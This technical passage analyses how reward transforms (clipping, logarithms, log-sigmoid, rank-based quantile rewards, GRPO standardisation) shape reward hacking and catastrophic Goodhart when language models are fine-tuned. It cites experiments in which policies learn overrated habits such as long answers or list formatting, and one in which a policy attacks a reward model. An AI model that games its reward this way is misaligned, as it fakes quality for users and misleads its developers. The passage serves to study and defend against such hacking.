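| 0.51 | 0.04 | 25.5 | 76% | 46 |
| 0.5 or less | no best policy | | | |

If every output scoring above 1,000 is a hack, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.55 nearly triples the share of hacks. A real language model's outputs have a highest possible score, so nothing becomes infinite. If that score is a million, the share of outputs above 1,000 is 9% at β = 0.6, 50% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.4. The share therefore rises steeply around the limit of β = 0.5 instead of jumping there.

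The limit also depends on the base of the logarithm. A base-10 logarithm is the natural logarithm divided by 2.3, so its limit for a = 2 is about 0.22.

Developers rarely know a, but they can estimate 1/a with the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the highest scores lie above a cut-off. For the exponential tail above, that average is 1/a, which is also the limit on β. When Kwa and colleagues applied the estimator to Starling's scores for random token strings, the estimate was about 0.20 in part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. They considered this consistent with a light tail. Even a steady estimate would describe only the sampled outputs, and training moves the policy towards outputs rarer than any in the sample.

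### Other tails

A lognormal reward U is heavy-tailed, but log U is normally distributed, so Z is finite at every β. If log U has standard deviation σ, the best policy raises the mean of log U by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1 and β = 0.25, the median of U rises to about 55 times its original value, at a KL divergence of 8 nats. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves at every β, even though the transformed reward is unbounded.

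If a reward U is log-Cauchy, log U has a Cauchy distribution and exceeds y with probability about 1/(πy). Even after the logarithm, the tail is heavier than the table's Pareto tail before any transform, and the mean of log U does not exist even under the base policy. A second logarithm would give an exponential tail and a limit of β = 1. For any number of logarithms, some distribution has a tail that is still too heavy after all of them are applied.

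Roots are weaker than logarithms. The square root of U exceeds y when U exceeds y², which for the Pareto reward has probability y^(−2a). The exponent doubles from 2 to 4, but a power law with exponent 4 is still heavy-tailed, so Z is infinite for every β and one can still construct a distribution with a high mean at almost no KL divergence. A cube root triples the exponent and fails for the same reason. Roots can help with tails between the exponential and the power law, such as P(U > x) = exp(−√x).

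| Raw reward | β with a best policy, after a square root | β with a best policy, after a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exp(−√x) | above 1 | every β |
| Lognormal | none | every β |
| Pareto, a = 2 | none | above 0.5 |
| Log-Cauchy | none | none |

A fixed upper limit would give "every β" in all four rows.

### Compression that steadies learning

Video game agents widely use roots and logarithms, but they do so because large rewards cause large corrections to the network, which is also the problem that led to clipping. Schaul and colleagues list nonlinear transforms of rewards and values among the "tricks of the trade" for this problem and report that typical losses differ by up to ten orders of magnitude between Atari games.

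Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, compressed the agent's estimates of future reward and left the rewards alone. Their function is

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The network stores h of the total future reward. To compute a new training target, the algorithm converts the estimate for the next step back to game points, discounts it, adds the reward in points and compresses the sum again. In a game without randomness, h does not change the best policy, because it preserves order. A hack that reliably earns a million points therefore remains the agent's first choice.

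When outcomes are random, compression can change the agent's choices, because the agent averages compressed values. Suppose one action earns 100 points for certain and another earns 2,000 points with probability 10%. The second earns 200 points on average, but its compressed value is 0.1 × h(2,000) = 6.4, compared with h(100) = 10.05 for the first, so the agent chooses the first.

The term 0.01z limits the slope of the inverse function to 100, which is necessary for the convergence proof. That proof covers random games only if the discount factor is below 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02, whereas the agent used 0.999. The term also makes h a poor remedy for heavy-tailed error, because beyond about 10,000 points the term is larger than the root and h grows in proportion to the score. Applied directly to a Pareto reward, h would leave the exponent at 2.

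According to Dann and Thangarajah, this compression became the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari scores, and Agent57, then the leading Atari agent, used it. In their combined game of Pong and Atlantis, an agent with compression did somewhat better than the Pop-Art agent. In a version of Pong whose rewards double with every point scored, both agents essentially failed. A logarithm would compress such rewards much further, but the slope of its inverse is unbounded, so the convergence proof does not apply.

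DreamerV3, the agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied to more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, does use a logarithm. It learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined sequences of events. Its symmetric logarithm also works for negative numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(|x| + 1).

In the simplest version, the network predicts symlog(x), and the inverse function converts the prediction back. This fails for uncertain rewards. If a reward is 1,000 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, the best prediction on the compressed scale is 0.69, which converts back to about 1 instead of the true average of 100. For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 therefore predicts probabilities for a set of values spaced exponentially between about −485 million and 485 million. It then averages those values on the original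 scale, weighted by probability, so its prediction in this example can be exactly 100.

The policy then maximises uncompressed returns. DreamerV3 divides these by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that distance exceeds 1. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that a few extreme returns would not shrink all the others. A rare hack therefore barely changes the divisor, and its return remains far above the rest. If the distance is 10, a hack that returns 1,000 still counts as 100. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) likewise describes symlog targets as a way to stabilise training. Neither method was meant to correct a faulty reward, and their success on Atari is no evidence that a logarithm corrects one.

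### The log-sigmoid reward

Language-model researchers have used a logarithm for the other purpose, after a sigmoid. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from the outputs they wanted the trained policy to produce. They call an output good if people would prefer it to a reference output, and they want the policy to sample from the base policy's good outputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of output y should then be proportional to

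π₀(y) · P(good | y).

The tilting formula gives π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β) for a reward u. At β = 1 the two agree if u is the logarithm of P(good | y), and other values of β raise that probability to the power 1/β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of beating the reference is σ(r − r_ref), so the reward should be

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

u approaches its upper limit of 0 when r is far above the reference, and is almost exactly r − r_ref, with no lower limit, when r is far below it. The upper limit keeps Z at or below 1, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. In the three-output example, with the ordinary answer as reference, the rewards are −0.693, −0.049 and almost 0, and the good answer is the most common output for β between 0.0053 and 0.140.

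Wang and colleagues illustrate the ceiling with two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. On the raw scale with β = 1, training multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about ten. On the log-sigmoid scale the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The reward model probably cannot distinguish two such answers reliably, so a factor of ten would mostly amplify noise.

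### Adding several rewards

The missing lower limit matters most when developers want an answer to be both helpful and harmless. If judgements of the two properties are independent for any given answer, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the two log-sigmoid rewards gives the reward for being good on both. Adding raw scores lets a high score on one property offset a low score on the other. The table gives each answer's points above the reference and compares three ways of adding.

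| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw scores | Sum of sigmoids | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| Better on both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.76 | −0.25 |
| Harmful, with a helpfulness hack | 30 | −10 | 20 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| Good, but wrongly scored as harmful | 3 | −10 | −7 | 0.95 | −10.0 |

The sum of raw scores ranks the harmful hack first. The sum of sigmoids rates it level with the reference, because the sigmoid of the harmlessness score is already near 0 and can barely fall further. Only the sum of log-sigmoids ranks it clearly below the reference, because helpfulness can add a limited amount while harm can subtract any amount.

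The last row shows the effect of having no lower limit. If a reward model wrongly scores a good answer 10 points below the reference on one property, that answer becomes about 5,800 times less likely at β = 1, relative to one that equals the reference. A sum of sigmoids would barely change their relative odds. The log-sigmoid sum therefore protects against errors that overrate an answer, but not against errors that underrate it. An answer that both reward models wrongly score highly still reaches the ceiling.

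Adding transformed rewards also changes the order of outputs, unlike transforming a single reward, so it can affect best-of-n. Wang and colleagues found that it improved best-of-n with up to 191 draws. They also trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, using PPO with a range of KL coefficients. Their reward models had 220 million parameters, and they evaluated the results with a larger reward model and, for the single rewards, PaLM 2 medium.

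With helpfulness or harmlessness alone, the log-sigmoid reward beat the raw reward at every level of KL divergence. It also reduced two habits that earned unmerited reward: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Fu and colleagues later found that the log-sigmoid reward's win rate fell after an early peak. When the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards were combined, the log-sigmoid version beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, even at low divergence, where there was little hacking. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain at low divergence to the way the rewards combine. The larger reward model was the main judge of the combined results, but it learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

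Subtracting the reference alone did not change the results, as the tilting formula predicts. The log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward. The usual reference was the 85th percentile of base-policy scores for each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. For harmlessness, it was the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". With several rewards, the references take the place of weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes the helpfulness reward level off sooner, so training then concentrates on harmlessness.

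### Raising a reward to a power

In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues ran the transform in reverse, raising scores to a power instead of taking a root. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on a dataset of conversations. The proxy reward came from a Qwen2.5-0.5B model trained on human preferences, and the evaluator that stood in for true value was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers first rescaled the proxy scores by the mean and spread of scores on base-policy outputs, then trained with GRPO on

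sign(r) · |r|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

They kept β at 1 for up to 1,500 steps, and every 10 steps scored the policy on 128 prompts outside the training set.

If the rescaled scores are roughly normal with standard deviation 1, the powers change them as follows.

| κ | Score 0.5 becomes | Score 2 becomes | Score 3 becomes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 64 | 729 | 102 |
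| 8 | 0.004 | 256 | 6,561 | 1,424 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 25,588 |

When a normal variable is raised to the power κ, its tail falls roughly like exp(−x^(2/κ)/2), which is heavy for every κ above 2. An eighth root would undo κ = 8, so taking a root fully removes this kind of heavy tail if developers know which root to take.

At κ = 1, the proxy and evaluator scores did not clearly diverge. At the higher powers under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the evaluator's score rose at first and then collapsed.

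Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with Rényi divergence of order α, for α from 2 to 10:

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. In the three-output example, raising mean proxy reward by 0.3 incurs a smaller KL penalty through the hack than through the good answer. At order 2, the same rise incurs a larger penalty through the hack, 4.6 nats compared with 0.70 through the good answer. In the experiment, the evaluator's score under the Rényi penalties typically rose and then levelled off, and it did not collapse at any of the four powers.

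Under a cap on Rényi divergence, the paper's best policy multiplies each output's base probability by (r − t)^(1/(α−1)), where t is a threshold that depends on the cap, and drops outputs scoring below t. KL-penalised training would produce the same policy for the reward log(r − t) with β = α − 1. Changing the penalty therefore has much the same effect as taking a logarithm, and has a similar limitation. For a Pareto reward with a = 2, the mean reward under a cap of order 2 or lower can still grow without bound, because the average of U² is infinite. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee assumes tails lighter than any power law, a condition that their transformed scores meet.

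The ranking never changed, so the scale caused the collapse. But raising κ makes the tail heavier and also makes the typical reward hundreds or thousands of times larger while β stays at 1, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. Some of the collapse could come from the KL penalty becoming negligible relative to the reward. Dividing each transformed reward by its new standard deviation would have tested this, though GRPO's usual standardisation within each group of answers may already remove part of the difference. The Rényi comparison has a similar problem. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so with the same β the Rényi runs also had a stricter penalty overall.

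The researchers made this heavy tail by hand, so it is not evidence that real reward models have one. In a second experiment, the extreme scores came from the reward model itself. A policy based on Qwen3-1.7B learned to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which received the policy's raw token IDs without the prompt. The two models use different vocabularies, so the same IDs can decode to normal text in one and nonsense in the other. Under the KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail and kept rising, while a separate reward model's scores for the decoded text rose and then fell. At Rényi orders 2 and 4, both scores rose together and levelled off. The researchers designed this setup to find such failures, and a chatbot trained on ordinary text would have far fewer ways to reach them.

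## Rewards based on rank

A root or a logarithm works only if it suits the tail of the raw reward, which developers rarely know. They can avoid the question by replacing each score with its rank among base-policy outputs to the same prompt. The quantile reward of an output y is

q(y) = P(U(y′) ≤ U(y)), with y′ drawn from π₀,

which is the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher than y.

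If no two outputs tie, the quantile rewards of base-policy outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the tail of the raw reward. For any u in that range, the outputs with q ≤ u are the lowest-scoring ones that together have probability u, so P(q ≤ u) = u. For the Pareto reward with tail 1/x², a score of 10 becomes 0.99 and a score of 1,000 becomes 0.999999. A log-Cauchy reward, which is heavy-tailed even after taking its logarithm, also becomes uniform.

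### A cap on how common any output can become

Because the distribution is known, the total Z in the tilting formula has an exact value:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

The best policy multiplies an output's base probability by exp(q/β)/Z. This factor is largest at q = 1, where it is almost exactly 1/β for small β. At β = 0.1, no output can become more than about ten times as common as under the base policy. Ties only raise Z, so this limit still holds when outputs tie. The online write-up of catastrophic Goodhart proposed a limit of this kind as an alternative to bounding the reward, and the quantile reward provides one for whole outputs.

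The cap protects well against hacks only when they are rare. If hacks score higher than everything else and have total probability p under the base policy, the best policy produces them with probability close to 1 − exp(−p/β).

| β | KL divergence | Hacks, if p is one in a million | Hacks, if p is one in 10,000 | Hacks, if p is one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 nats | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
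| 0.01 | 3.6 nats | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 5.9 nats | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0003 | 7.1 nats | 0.3% | 28% | over 99.9% |

Hacks still rank first, so if the base policy already uses an overrated, long-winded style 1% of the time, that style comes to dominate at β = 0.001, as it would under many other rewards.

The tilted policy nearly matches best-of-n. At β = 0.1 it puts 9.5% of its probability on the top 1% of outputs, and best-of-10 puts 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% there. If the reward is log q instead of q, the tilting factor is proportional to q^(1/β), and the tilted policy is exactly the distribution of the best of 1/β + 1 draws. Near the top, log q is close to q − 1, so the two rewards favour top-ranked outputs almost equally.

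### Fitting the best policy by regression

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the exact value of Z to train without a critic and without drawing new outputs from the policy. Taking logarithms of the tilting formula and multiplying by β gives

β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = q(y) − β log Z.

Every quantity on the right is a known number or one that developers can estimate. The method, QRPO, first draws n reference outputs from the base policy for each prompt and scores them. The quantile reward of a training output is then the share of these n scores that do not exceed its own. Finally, gradient descent adjusts the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides,

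(q(y) − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)))².

With a raw reward, this approach is hard to use because a few very high scores dominate any estimate of Z. If scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.1, a usable estimate requires around e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

Under this loss, training from the base policy makes an output more likely only if its q exceeds β log Z. This threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1, so only the top 23% of base-policy outputs gain probability. At β = 0.01, only about the top 5% do.

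Matrenok and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct, on two chat datasets. They also trained the Llama model on LeetCode programming problems. The chat reward came from the reward model ArmoRM, and the programming reward was the share of test cases passed. DPO and SimPO, two of the rival methods, learn from pairs of answers marked better and worse, while REBEL learns from the difference between two raw scores. Each method had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models. For chat, the table gives the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 preview on AlpacaEval 2.

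| Task | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air chat data | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback chat data | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air chat data | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback chat data | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama, LeetCode tests passed | 20.9% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

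QRPO came first or tied for first in every row. REBEL is the closest to a control because it keeps the raw reward scale, but it also trains on pairs instead of single outputs, so its lower results do not isolate the effect of ranks. The experiments also give little evidence about reward hacking. The Llama models trained on Magpie-Air with QRPO and REBEL showed little of the usual bias towards long answers, unlike those trained with DPO and SimPO. REBEL uses raw scores, so ranks cannot be the reason. Matrenok and colleagues credit ArmoRM, a reward model trained to resist that bias. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model trained with QRPO won 65.6% of comparisons before the adjustment for length and 49.8% after it, so some of its wins were probably due to longer answers.

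The successful runs also differed greatly from the theory. They used one reference output per prompt on Magpie-Air, three on UltraFeedback and 20 on LeetCode. With a single reference, the quantile reward is 1 if the output scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, which is a yes-or-no version of the sigmoid's win probability. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003. With one reference at that β, the loss trains the policy toward making each losing output less likely by a factor of e³³²⁵. No training run gets near that target, so the exact best policy and the table of hacks above describe only the direction of training. Matrenok and colleagues report that at small β the policy improves quickly at first and later deteriorates sharply. They consider that setting unsuitable for large training runs that must preserve many skills, and recommend several rounds at a larger β with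 fresh outputs between rounds.

### The same reward in InfAlign

*InfAlign* derives nearly the same reward from the goal of winning comparisons. An output's calibrated reward is the probability that it scores higher than a random output from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. A policy's average calibrated reward is therefore its win rate against the base policy, according to the reward model. Maximising this average with a KL penalty gives the highest win rate possible at the resulting KL divergence. If there are no ties, the optimal policy's win rate and divergence depend only on β, not on the prompt or reward model. At β = 0.1, they are 90% and 1.3 nats.

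With ties, the two definitions part company. In the three-output example, the ordinary answer has a quantile reward of 0.989999 under QRPO's definition, because it ties with itself. Under InfAlign's definition it has 0.495. The good answer and the hack are near 1 under both. At β = 0.1 the good answer makes up 1.1% of outputs with QRPO's reward and 60% with InfAlign's. The half-win rule gives a much stronger signal when most base-policy outputs are alike, at the price of the cap, since the good answer has become 60 times as common. (For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues suggest counting how often each occurs and computing Z from the counts.)

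InfAlign estimates the calibrated reward from 100 base-policy outputs per prompt and trains with PPO, which draws new outputs throughout. The calibration took about 29% of the training time. The policy and reward model were both PaLM 2 S. The judge was a larger model, PaLM 2 M, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. At the same divergence, policies trained on the calibrated reward won more often than those from earlier methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about equally often on summaries.

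Developers who know how the model will be used can apply a further function to the calibrated reward u. For a system that draws four answers and keeps the best, exp(10u) achieved a win rate up to 8 percentage points higher than the best competing method. Moving from the 99th to the 100th percentile raises this reward 134 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 51st. The reward stays bounded, but most of the incentive is again at the top of the ranking, where hacks are found.

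The paper also tests directly for hacking, but the result is hard to interpret. The researchers added "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in the helpfulness training data, and a stock refusal to the start of the preferred harmlessness answers. They then tested reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had the phrase. The calibrated models stayed more accurate. But ranking the scores for a prompt can't reverse the order of two answers, so it can't turn a wrong choice into a right one. The improvement must come from another difference between the models, perhaps training a model on calibrated scores. The researchers also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy against them.

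### Lost margins and coarse ranks

Ranks discard the distance between scores even when it matters. The bad trade from the section on clipping crashes on 1% of days. If the base policy's daily profits are spread evenly between −$1,000 and $1,000, the trade gets a rank of 1 on a good day and 0 on a crash, or 0.99 on average. A certain profit of $980 also gets 0.99, so the agent would be indifferent between the two, although the trade loses $4,010 a day on average.

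Conversely, ranks exaggerate the differences between answers on easy prompts. If every base-policy answer is about equally good, the raw scores differ mainly by noise, but the ranks still run from 0 to 1. Training then pushes as hard on this prompt as on one where the best answer is far better than the worst.

A sample of references also measures the top ranks poorly. The standard error of an estimated quantile is √(q(1 − q)/n). For a true quantile of 0.99 and n = 100 it is 0.01, as large as the distance from 0.99 to the maximum of 1. InfAlign bounds the error for all outputs at once. With 95% probability, 100 samples put every estimate within 0.136 of its true value. Putting every estimate within 0.01 with the same probability would take about 18,000 samples. These errors matter more when β is small. With 100 references, scoring above one more reference raises the reward by 0.01, which raises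 an output's relative probability by 10% at β = 0.1 and multiplies it by 22,000 at β = 0.001.

Coarse ranks have the advantage that the estimated reward is flat above the highest-scoring reference, like a clip at that score, because any output that beats all n references gets a reward of exactly 1. In the three-output example, 100 references almost never contain the hack, so the hack and the good answer get the same reward.

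### Ranks within a batch

Evolution strategies have used ranks for longer. These methods change a model's parameters at random, score each changed copy, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) gives each copy a fixed weight according to its place in the batch, so no increasing transform of the scores changes the update. It reports that the exact weights mattered little. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) uses ranks because extreme scores distort the update and can make the search settle too early. Its weights are zero for the lower half of the batch and rise steadily over the upper half. A common modern formula for the weights, described in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026), is rank/N − 0.5 for a batch of N. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) tests random changes in opposite pairs and keeps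 only the sign of the difference between their scores.

Ranking within a batch needs no reference outputs, but it rewards the best answer even in a bad batch. With N = 8, the top copy gets 0.5 whether all eight are excellent or all eight are useless. Ranking against a fixed base policy can distinguish these cases, because eight useless answers might all fall in the bottom tenth of the base policy's answers. But if the base policy has no good answers to a prompt, its best answer still gets the top reward.

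Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that fixed references become less useful as the policy improves. Once it is far better than the base policy, nearly every output beats every reference, so the ranks carry little information. They propose replacing the base policy with the latest policy between rounds. This makes the ranks informative again, but the cap then applies afresh in each round, so a hack's probability can keep growing. Suppose a hack with a base probability of one in a million always ranks first, all other outputs have distinct scores, and every round at β = 0.1 reaches its best policy. The hack becomes about ten times as common in each of the first five rounds, reaching 10% of outputs, and makes up 73% after the sixth.

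### Standardised scores in GRPO

GRPO also compares outputs within a batch, but it standardises their scores instead of ranking them. For each prompt, it draws a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

Standardising limits each advantage in a group of G to √(G − 1), however large the raw reward. The G advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one of them is z, the others sum to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(G − 1). Therefore z² · G/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives z ≤ √(G − 1). In a group of 8 the limit is √7, or about 2.65. (Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the variance, which lowers the limit to 2.47.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*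 (2026) notes that in a group of two, standardising keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

The limit applies to the hack's advantage, but the hack still changes the other responses' advantages through the group's mean and standard deviation. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight that contain one hack scoring 30 points above the reference, both when GRPO standardises the raw scores and when it standardises their sigmoids.

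| The seven honest answers, in points above the reference | Hack, raw | Best honest answer, raw | Hack, sigmoid | Best honest answer, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0, one at 3 | 2.63 | −0.11 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| 4 to 7, in half-point steps | 2.63 | −0.19 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| All at 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

With raw scores, the good answer in the first row gets a negative advantage, so training makes it less common. The sigmoid fixes this in the first two rows but has no effect in the last. There, the honest answers have a sigmoid reward of 0.9997 and the hack has 1, a gap that would change their relative probabilities by less than 1% under KL-penalised training at β = 0.05. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation enlarges the gap until the hack has the largest possible advantage. This doesn't happen in every group near the ceiling. In the second row, the differences among the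 honest answers determine the standard deviation. Groups like the last row should become more common as the policy's answers become more alike, which may partly explain why Fu and colleagues found little benefit from the sigmoid under GRPO.

The same enlargement applies to noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that, in a group of eight, an answer that beats seven tied ones by the smallest possible step gets the same advantage as a correct answer among seven wrong ones. If that step is within the reward's error, chance decides which answer training favours. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the resulting update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Only exact ties are safe, because a group whose rewards are all equal has no variance and gives no signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out.

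Giving a reward term a small weight does not protect against this either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn a bounded bonus on top of their task reward. When every attempt in a group fails, the task rewards are equal and the bonus can supply nearly all of the variation, so it can dominate the advantages even with a very small weight. The paper calls this "bounded returns, unbounded advantages". Programs usually add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, one millionth by default in that paper's software, but this only matters when the gaps between rewards are tiny. If one answer's reward is three millionths higher than those of seven tied answers, it still gets about half the maximum advantage.

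Developers can leave out the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between these three widely used algorithms, of which only Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, and made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, an option that *Many Right Answers* analyses. If the batch standard deviation is 0.2, the hack in the last row of the table gets an advantage of 0.0015 instead of 2.65.

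Whether removing the division is safe depends on the reward. Removing it lets the ceiling on sigmoid rewards work as intended, but with raw rewards the division is the only limit on a hack's advantage. Without it, a raw score of 30 among seven zeros gives an advantage of about 26.

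## When many outputs earn the maximum reward

Clipping gives the hack and the good answer equal rewards, and coarse ranks and pass/fail checks can do the same. The tilting formula then multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the reward favours neither, and at every β the ratio of hacks to good answers stays as it was under the base policy.

As β goes to zero, only outputs that earn the ceiling c remain, so under a transform f the policy's mean true value tends to

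E[V | f(U) = c],

averaged over base-policy outputs. Best-of-n tends to the same value as n grows, provided it breaks ties at random. A KL penalty matters here even when β is tiny, because nothing else chooses among the tied outputs. With β exactly zero, a policy that always produces the hack earns as much as one that always produces the good answer.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

The three-output example is an easy prompt, where the base policy gives the good answer 1% of the time and the hack 0.0001% of the time. On a hard prompt, the outputs have the same scores and true values, but the base policy gives the good answer 0.0001% of the time and the hack 0.1% of the time. With a clip at 3, the good answer and the hack each earn 3 on both prompts.

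| β | Easy: good | Easy: hack | Easy: mean V | Hard: good | Hard: hack | Hard: mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 0.03 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.000003 |
| 1 | 16.9% | 0.002% | 0.51 | 0.002% | 2.0% | 0.00006 |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 0.008% | 2.41 | 0.03% | 28.8% | 0.0009 |
| 0.25 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 2.998 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 0.003 |
| towards 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 2.9997 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.003 |

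The difference barely shows in the training reward. At β = 0.25, the mean clipped reward is 2.998 on the easy prompt and 2.982 on the hard one.

Training on the hard prompt raises mean true value about a thousandfold, so the result doesn't count as catastrophic Goodhart. The example is therefore consistent with the claim by Kwa and colleagues that a bounded reward prevents it. However, the trained policy still hacks the reward 99.9% of the time and obtains a thousandth of the available value.

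If every output that earns the maximum reward is either a good answer with value v or a worthless hack, the limit of the expected value is v · g/(g + h), where g and h are the base probabilities of good answers and hacks. Reaching 90% of v requires good answers to be nine times as common as hacks. Only the ratio of g to h matters in this formula, although a good answer that never appears in training can't be reinforced. Using the trained policy as the new base policy and training again doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same.

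The best ceiling depends on what the base policy can already do, and a lower one can help a great deal on a hard prompt like this. Suppose the prompt also has an adequate answer with U = 1, V = 1 and a base probability of 5%, taken from the ordinary answer's share. With the clip at 3, mean true value peaks at about 0.22, near β = 0.5, and then falls towards 0.003 as the hack becomes more likely. With the clip at 1, the adequate answer also earns the maximum reward, and because it is fifty times as likely as the hack under the base policy, the limit is 0.98. The same low ceiling did harm on the easy prompt, because the adequate answer took probability from the good one.

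### Scales without ties

A logarithm, a sigmoid or an exact rank still gives the hack a slightly higher reward than the good answer, so the policy produces only the hack as β goes to zero. Mean true value then goes to zero on the easy prompt too, where clipping gives almost 3. A smooth scale only lowers the β at which the hack becomes more likely than the good answer, from 2.9 for the raw reward to 0.005 for the sigmoid.

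Above that point a smooth scale behaves much like a clip, because outputs whose rewards lie within β of each other are nearly tied. On the sigmoid scale, an output is within β of the maximum if it scores at least log((1 − β)/β) above the reference. This threshold is 2.9 points at β = 0.05, 5.3 at β = 0.005 and 7.6 at β = 0.0005. The good answer, at 3 points, is nearly tied with the hack at β = 0.05 and well behind it at the two smaller values.

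On the hard prompt, the sigmoid's mean true value peaks at about 0.0011, near β = 0.055, compared with 0.003 for the clip at its best setting. The hack starts out a thousand times as common as the good answer, and its slightly higher reward can only widen that gap.

### Training that lowers true value

Training improved on the base policy in the hard prompt only because the ordinary answer had V = 0. If that answer had V = 0.5, the base policy would average 0.5 and the trained policy would still end at 0.003. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of such a drop in true value where every quantity lies between 0 and 1. True value is the probability that an output is acceptable. The reward is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, one that has no intrinsic connection to acceptability but that people rewarded in the preference data.

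| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On base-policy outputs, the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. But the hack has the highest reward, by 0.02, and the tilting formula gives the following policies.

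| β | Best answer | Fair answer | Hack | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | under 0.001% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | under 0.001% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

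Acceptability peaks near β = 0.035 and drops below the base policy's at about β = 0.008. Between the peak and the limit, the mean reward rises by only 0.02 while acceptability falls by more than half. Clipping the reward at 0.62 would fix this case by making the best answer tie with the hack. Since the base policy gives the best answer 24.5 times as often as the hack, acceptability in the limit would be 0.880, higher than the unclipped reward achieves at any β.

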